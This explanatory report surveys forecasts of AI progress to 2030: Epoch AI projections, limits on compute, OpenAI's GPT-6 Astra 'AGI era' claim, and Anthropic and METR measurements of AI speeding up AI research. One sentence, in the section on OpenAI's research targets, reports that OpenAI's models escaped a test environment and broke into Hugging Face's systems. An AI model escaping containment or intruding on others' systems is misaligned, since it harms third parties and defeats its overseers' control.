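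- **Software.** AI would solve SWE-bench, a set of real faults in public code, in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take an engineer about eight hours, in 2027. By 2030 it would fix faults, add features and write difficult scientific programs from a plain description. Epoch was unsure how much supervision it would need on open-ended projects, such as designing a new database.
- **Mathematics.** AI could solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with checkable answers, as early as 2027. It would then help mathematicians to develop rough arguments and turn them into formal proofs. Epoch thought it merely plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030.
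- **Biology.** AI would soon predict well how a small molecule fits a protein, but predicting which proteins interact with each other would take longer. It would answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030.
- **Weather.** AI forecasts already improved on traditional ones at ranges from hours to weeks, and were cheap to run. The remaining work was to predict rare events, state probabilities more accurately and bring in more sensor data.

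The gap between what AI can do and its practical effect is clearest in biology. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the study, Epoch AI expects few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025, because clinical trials take years. Hassabis's Isomorphic Labs, for example, had still not begun a trial in the autumn of 2026. Software has no such delay, since a programmer can test new code within minutes.

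Epoch projects much smaller increases in productivity than in compute. Epoch considers it almost certain that scientists will have AI assistants as useful as the ones programmers had in 2025. With less confidence, it expects a productivity gain of at least 10% to 20% in tasks that do not involve experiments. It bases this estimate on evidence from programmers, which is mixed. Six of seven field studies found gains of 20% to 70%, but the seventh, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed people down by 20%.

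To estimate AI's effect on the whole economy, Epoch AI used a model in which people could do about 34% of US work tasks remotely. If AI doubled output in a tenth of those tasks, GDP would rise by 1% to 2%, and if it did so in half of them, by 6% to 10%. The gains are smaller than the share of tasks suggests because tasks depend on one another. For example, a software company that writes twice as much code with the same sales team will not sell twice as much. The model does not estimate when these gains would arrive. Epoch thought the smaller gain possible by 2030 but found it hard to imagine businesses reorganising fast enough for the larger one. It expected AI to be at least as important as the internet by 2030, with a "radically transformed world" in sight but not yet here. That would fit a modest reading of Pichai's "dramatic", but not Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution.

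### Which projections 2026 overtook

AI progressed fastest in mathematics. Benjamin Todd reports in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier by September 2026. In August 2025, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and reach 97% only in 2030. Epoch had used proving a substantial new theorem as its example of a task on which AI showed little improvement, but Todd writes that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. Epoch's forecast for mathematics proved much too cautious, though it had warned that its method could not foresee such breakthroughs.

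Models' progress on benchmarks has not so far made them competent office workers, however. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI ability.

AI developers' revenue has also grown faster than Epoch projected. Epoch expected it to triple each year and reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Todd estimates that the leading developers' revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year that autumn. Even if it only tripled each year from then on, it would pass $300 billion in late 2027.

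Costs are also ahead of schedule. In the spring of 2026, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost about $35 billion, Epoch AI estimates. To reach $200 billion by the start of 2030, the cost of the largest data centre would need to grow only 1.6 times a year, compared with 1.9 times in the past. The big cloud companies may find it hard to sustain this growth, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

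The lower of Epoch AI's projections for electricity already looks too low. It put AI at 1.2% of world demand in 2030, equivalent to about 36 GW running all year. Epoch AI reported that by July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, as much as New York state. The 2025 study's higher projection was 2.4%, or 640 terawatt-hours, and assumed that AI's consumption doubled every year from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023. But seven doublings make 1,280 terawatt-hours, nearly 5% of the projected total, so the higher figure is also too low on its own assumption.

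The supply of chips is growing at close to the projected rate. Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

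The growth of the largest sites may be about to slow. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 1.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2026. On that trend it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. But the largest site that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have only 3.7 million. Companies could still announce others, but a site of this size takes about two years to build, so most of those due by then should already be visible. Even if the largest sites grow more slowly, developers can train one model across several sites.

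Both of Epoch's reports depend on the size of the largest training run, which has become the hardest number to check. In spring 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That matches fourfold annual growth from GPT-4. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have been about three times larger by spring 2026. Such a run may well have taken place, but the leading companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. To get from Grok 4 to 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030, the largest run has to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which is slower than in the past.

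### AGI by 2030 or slower progress

Todd first published his article in March 2025 as *The case for AGI by 2030* and updated it in October 2026. It appears on 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that urges people to work on the risks of AI and so benefits from a sense of urgency. He argues that compute and research staff cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030, so by then either AI will be able to sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

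He reasons in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it grows roughly 300,000-fold in five years, as much as it did between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. Another increase of that size, starting from GPT-4, would end in 2028.

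Chips are the first obstacle after that. AI already takes about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. Once AI takes nearly all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Todd thinks this might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 each year, or a little over 50%.

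Staffing is another obstacle. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of talented people.

Josh You reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have quadrupled their compute each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's total, which has only tripled annually. Together they had 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and both growth rates continue, they will have about 80% after five years, and their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's total.

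For the quadrupling to continue after that, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, because chips' performance per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold a year. You suggests that spending on AI infrastructure might be $1 trillion in 2027. Three such increases would take it to $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year, which only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

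### Does slower growth in compute mean slower progress?

Todd estimates that if compute growth slows, the progress that used to take two years will take three to five, and that if research staffing growth slows as well, it will take five to seven. A simple model, which assumes that AI improves by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, gives similar results. In this model, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The slower and faster algorithm gains in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

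| Case | Compute growth per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Effective compute growth per year | Time for two years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2 years |
| Compute slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.3 years |
| Both slow | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 6.1 years |
| Compute slows, algorithms speed up | 1.5× | 8× | 12× | 2 years |

The last row shows Todd's alternative to a slowdown. Algorithms would have to improve eightfold a year instead of threefold to make up for scarce chips. That is hard to imagine unless AI does much of the research.

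The evidence for the model's main assumption is mixed. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 14% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. But differences in compute accounted for only 45% of the variation in scores between models. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

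A change of method can matter more than a change in compute growth. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since companies began training models to reason step by step in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so progress more than doubled in speed without a matching change in compute growth. Another such discovery around 2030 could offset a chip shortage for several years, and Todd himself expects at least one new method by then.

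However, some of that acceleration cannot be repeated. Todd points out that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly by moving compute from other kinds of training, but from now on it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. If AI cannot take over the research, this makes the third row of the table more likely than the second.

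A slowdown would also be gradual. You notes that there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies that kept their spending level would still add chips every year, and the chips would be better. More spending could ease some of the limits too. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, which is small compared with trillions in AI revenue.

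The turning point is less decisive in Todd's own odds than in his argument. He gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects will arrive within the next few years, a 30% chance that it will arrive later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and he says these numbers can move by 25 points from day to day. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the yearly chance of such AI arriving, if it has not already, is about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If the first period ends a year earlier, the chance falls from 20% a year to 9%. Either way, the early 2030s remain a likely time for such AI to arrive.

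Todd expects these limits to take hold between 2028 and 2032, so a world without AGI in 2030 would still have had most of the growth in compute that Epoch projected. A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason to doubt Pichai's forecast of dramatic progress by 2030, but a better reason to doubt his forecast that AGI would follow "slightly after". If AGI were two years away at the start of 2030, judged by the recent pace of progress, it would arrive in the spring of 2033 with slower growth in compute alone, and in early 2036 with slower algorithmic progress as well.

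## OpenAI's declaration of an AGI era in 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived. He was presenting GPT-6 Astra, the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pichai had expected AGI slightly after 2030. If Brockman was right, the only open question about 2030 is how much AGI will have changed the world by then.

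### What OpenAI's leaders said

Brockman hedged his claim. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was firmer about his own opinion, saying "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, and other reporters that it had come in bits and pieces.

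Two days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the question on the first episode of the journalist Alex Heath's podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

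A third position had appeared in late August. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, names Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as the executive who estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. It also reports that Altman said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. TMTPost takes both statements from reports it does not name.

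Even if Chen said it, the 80% figure isn't enough to work out a date. OpenAI began at the end of 2015. If it had covered 80% of the distance by August 2026 at a steady pace, it would finish in the spring of 2029. If the final 20% takes 80% of the time, the rule Pichai applied to self-driving cars, it would need another four decades. In August 2026, Altman's own date was four months away.

### Astra and the charter's definition

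OpenAI has used several definitions of AGI, including "generally smarter than humans", but the one in its charter is the easiest to test. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

The evidence for Astra is strongest on autonomy. It operates software through the screen, as a person does, so a company doesn't have to write a separate connection to each program. Brockman said that writing those connections had held agents back for years. OpenAI reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return from a wage statement and format a legal contract while it handled unrelated requests. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6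 Sol. The test gives partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra finished.

The charter also requires AI to outperform people. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, that come closest to paid work:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
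| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

Astra leads in every row, and it more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show whether a score of 41% is better or worse than a competent office worker's.

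OpenAI's GDPval test does make the comparison. It uses tasks that experts design from their own occupations, and experts grade the results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials, which is odd for a company that defines AGI by economically valuable work. A high score would have supported Brockman's claim but not proved it. In 2025, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that models did well on GDPval-style tasks, where the brief, data and required format are specified in advance. They seemed weaker in occupations that depend on long-term relationships or on working out what a client really wants.

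Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks is better evidence, and it counts against Brockman. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, a later and stronger version, fell short of the standard for an employee. But Epoch is one small research institute, and its work may be harder to automate than most office work.

The word "most" in the charter's definition is a further obstacle. Epoch assumed in its economic model that people can do only about 34% of American work tasks remotely. If so, an AI that did all of those tasks better than people would still fall well short of "most". Remote work tends to pay well, so its share by value is probably higher, but the definition also covers nursing, building and cooking. A computer-using agent can satisfy it only if "work" means work at a computer, which is how many people in the industry seem to read it.

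Astra therefore did not meet the charter's bar on the evidence OpenAI published. It is also unclear whether Astra was the first model to come close. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was barely ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI because of its general ability would need a reason not to count the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 as well.

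### The score on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman emphasized a different result, OpenAI's reported score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This test from the ARC Prize Foundation puts a system into unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. An average human tester scores 48%, according to TechRepublic.

Astra got that score inside OpenAI's own harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its memory. With the test's standard harness, it scored 66% according to Forlini, or 62.7% according to the ARC Prize breakdown that TMTPost cites. The harness can make a very large difference to a score. In August, the chipmaker Nvidia reported 100% on the test's public set with a system built around Claude Opus 5, a model that scores only about 30% without such a system.

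The harness matters most for comparing Astra with its rivals. Even the lower scores are above the human average and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Using a harness isn't obviously cheating, either. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and colleagues, and the charter refers to systems, which would include the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 still covers only one part of intelligence. The foundation called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and leaves out much else. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. That seems likely,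 since GPT-6 Astra still got some of the elementary questions on Humanity's First Exam wrong.

### The Microsoft clause

For years, a declaration of AGI would have had financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, held exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could give outside developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to TMTPost, these rights and the companies' revenue sharing were to end once AGI arrived. An independent panel of experts had to verify that AGI had arrived.

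OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which was about $40 billion a year by mid-2026. Ending the payments would have saved OpenAI around $8 billion a year at that rate. Both companies therefore had a strong interest in what "AGI" meant, so it made sense to have outsiders decide.

The companies first loosened the arrangement in October 2025, with a new agreement in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its priority in supplying computing power. They loosened it again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying its 20% until 2030 whatever progress its technology makes, up to a cap reported in the press to be $38 billion, though neither company has confirmed this. On the day of the launch, Microsoft began offering Astra to its own customers.

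So Brockman could announce an AGI era without costing Microsoft anything or having to convince a panel. Under the old contract, the same announcement would have started a dispute that somebody had to resolve with evidence. The contract change removed the only formal check on the claim, but it also removed one motive for declaring AGI too early, since OpenAI no longer escapes its payments by doing so.

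### A sales pitch or a judgement for later

Critics think OpenAI had another motive. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and TMTPost argues that a credible claim to AGI is the most powerful story an AI company can tell investors. Walsh agreed with Altman that the term was marketing, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Siegler thought Brockman was using "AGI" as a marketing term because it had become one. He complained that declaring AGI would make people expect the world to change overnight, when nothing would. Jensen Huang, who wrote that "AGI has arrived", is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI.

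OpenAI's commercial motive doesn't make its claim false, but Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has an objection that doesn't depend on motive. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Without a stable definition, she sees no way to judge that Astra has crossed a line. By the same reasoning, nobody can show that Astra falls short. The charter's definition is easier to test than she suggests, because an evaluator could take a random sample of paid tasks, have both people and the AI do them, and count how often the AI does better.

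Bauschard offers the best defence of Brockman. He reads "AGI era" as the kind of historical claim people can make only in retrospect. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most features of today's phones. Brockman similarly argued that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", and perhaps at this model. Bauschard doesn't think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI, and he admits that a claim about an era is hard to disprove.

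Historians date an era from its consequences. People say smartphones began an era because they changed how billions of people lived. An equally capable phone that nobody bought would not have had that effect. A claim to have entered the AGI era is therefore partly a forecast of societal impact, and Astra's test scores can support only the part about capability. By September 2028, when Brockman's couple of years are up, it should be clearer whether anything important started with Astra rather than with a model from the year before or after.

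Astra's cybersecurity abilities could matter a great deal whether or not people call the model AGI. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. During one evaluation it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI blocked the most advanced of these abilities in the versions it released.

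### Altman's forecast that AGI would matter less

Altman had already guessed at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). This reverses Pichai's order by putting AGI before dramatic progress.

The title of Heath's article points to the main difficulty, which is that the forecast depends on how AGI is defined. If the bar is low enough, AGI will almost certainly arrive early and change little, because a system that barely clears it can't do very much. The forecast is bold only if the bar is high, because it would be very strange for an AI to outperform people at most paid work and still leave the economy much as it was.

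Altman has moved between these readings. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he said the term was not very useful, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Also in January, he told Bloomberg that AGI was "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had a scale of five levels, and he said one could find people who would call each of them AGI. In a later podcast covered by Windows Central, he suggested that AGI might already have passed unnoticed.

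Altman gave a fuller reason in August 2026, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra that the Chinese site Huxiu summarised. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry immediately. He attributed the delay to the economy's enormous inertia, as people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He welcomed the delay because it makes the transition smoother, but said everyone, including him, had been too optimistic about timing. He also rejected a prediction by Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, that 2026 would reshuffle every business.

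GPT-4 is a poor test of this theory, because it might have left the software industry intact only because it was too weak to do the work. Altman's second example has a similar flaw. He said he still copies and pastes and deals with email much as he did 20 years ago, even though he has OpenAI's coding agent. But he blamed the product, which could not yet take over his old habits. That sounds more like a missing capability than inertia. Better evidence would be a system that employers ignore even though it demonstrably does a job better and more cheaply than people.

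His remarks around the launch were less calm. On 3 September he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* reports that four days later he said anyone who wanted a company now had "genius-level employees". But his examples were small. One person had built software with an earlier model and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month each, or about $300,000 a year. That is a good living for one person, and programs for so few users were rarely worth an engineer's salary before. It would take more than three million such businesses to bring in $1 trillion a year.

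Altman's record on timing somewhat supports his present caution. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. If he was too early about agents, he may well be right that the economy takes longer than he used to think. But the error is also a reason to doubt his date for an internal AGI, which was less than a month away in early December 2026.

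### OpenAI's targets for automating research

OpenAI's most useful forecasts avoid the word AGI and instead give a specific capability and a month. In October 2025 the company set goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Many forecasters expect an automated AI researcher to set off much faster progress.

OpenAI released Astra in the month of the first deadline. It said that, for the first time, earlier models had played a significant part in supervising a new model's training. That is a step towards automated research, but supervision could mean little more than watching a long run for faults, whereas an intern has to take an assigned question, plan the experiments, run them and interpret the results. Astra's score of 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks suggests that its work would still need a lot of checking.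 OpenAI's models produced far more impressive results in mathematics that autumn, but a computer can check a proof step by step, while experiments on AI models are slow, expensive and often ambiguous.

The launch announcement did not mention the intern and gave no labour uplift for OpenAI's researchers, so it did not show that the company had met its first target. OpenAI may have met it internally, and could reasonably say so, since human interns range from people who tidy data to people who write good papers. A measurable target would state how long a project the system can finish unaided and how often its results hold up.

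The 2028 target is harder to fudge and much more important, because an automated researcher is the most plausible way to keep up the recent pace of progress once chips run short. If OpenAI built one on time, it would have 21 months to use it before 2030, and a one-year delay would leave nine. Delay is a real possibility, since Altman slowed parts of the company's research and postponed a major training run after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as he told Heath in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*.

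## Anthropic's forecasts and METR's measurement of AI speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the speedup has begun. He has also made some of the industry's earliest dated forecasts, and the date of one has already passed.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

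Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knows of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace that powerful AI could also work alone on tasks that take a person days or weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at once. Anthropic often calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

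The bar is near the top of the *Levels of AGI* scale, since a Nobel Prize winner is well above the 99th percentile of scientists. But it only covers "most disciplines", so a system could meet it and still miscount objects in a photograph.

By early December 2026, AI had arguably reached this standard in mathematics, where it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but probably not in AI research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals. The forecast has a few months left and looks more likely to miss than to come true, though perhaps not by much.

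In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of all code by mid-September of that year, a prediction AI Forecast Ledger grades as wrong. In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Anthropic put Claude's share of even its own code at "more than 80%". Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported. The prediction therefore came true about a year late and only at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to use AI as much as it can.

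In May 2025, Amodei made his best-known forecast of AI's effect on society, telling Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Because he said "could", the forecast would not strictly be wrong even if neither happened.

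Anthropic's staff share much of his optimism. In surveys that the company published in October 2026 as The AI expectations gap, 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. The employees' view deserves weight because they can see unreleased models, but they also chose to join a company whose founders expected rapid progress. And making one such discovery requires much less than powerful AI does, because a system could make a brilliant discovery in chemistry and still be a mediocre engineer.

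### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. One is the share of AI research and development that AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

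*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. No category reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

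Claude's ratings of its own work need an independent check, and the share of work it does is weak evidence of how much faster the staff work. Suppose the 26% had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed. The staff would then finish in 74% of the time, which is 1.35 times as fast. Any much larger gain has to come from the work that people still do together with Claude.

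The volume of code is an even worse measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the third quarter, according to the securities filing, it was over 45 times as much as in 2024. If code volume measured productivity, engineers would have become more than five times as productive in three months.

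Anthropic also surveyed its researchers in March 2026, and 130 of them estimated how much they produced with the model Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true productivity gain was somewhat lower.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a better check on these figures. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment,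 but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This is an estimate of AI R&D acceleration, which is how fast AI capabilities improve as a multiple of a stated earlier rate. AP (2026) reported the estimate as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but it covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on those is only part of AI progress.

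The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models over time even when old tests have become too easy. Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI chooses these numbers so that the scores they predict are as close as possible to the real ones:

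expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 95% when α(C − D) is 3 and just over 99% when it is 5. Near the top of a benchmark, a large rise in capability adds only a few points, and a few faulty questions can hide that gain. METR warned that this is a growing problem with Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

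Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Including recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated models from the day most employees could use them, although METR did not try the unreleased ones itself. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models don't fit that account.

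When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide to real ability. A speed-up of 1.4 gives about five months of extra progress a year, compared with about eleven months for a speed-up of 1.9.

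### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other causes probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

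The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI's contribution to research caused it, because progress has accelerated before when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so the new acceleration is harder to dismiss as a recovery from an unusually slow period. But the earlier acceleration also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself.

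Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it.

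Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and Bot Mutiny lists some facts that bear on this. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. On the other hand, its staff do not seem to have been looking for a large effect. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

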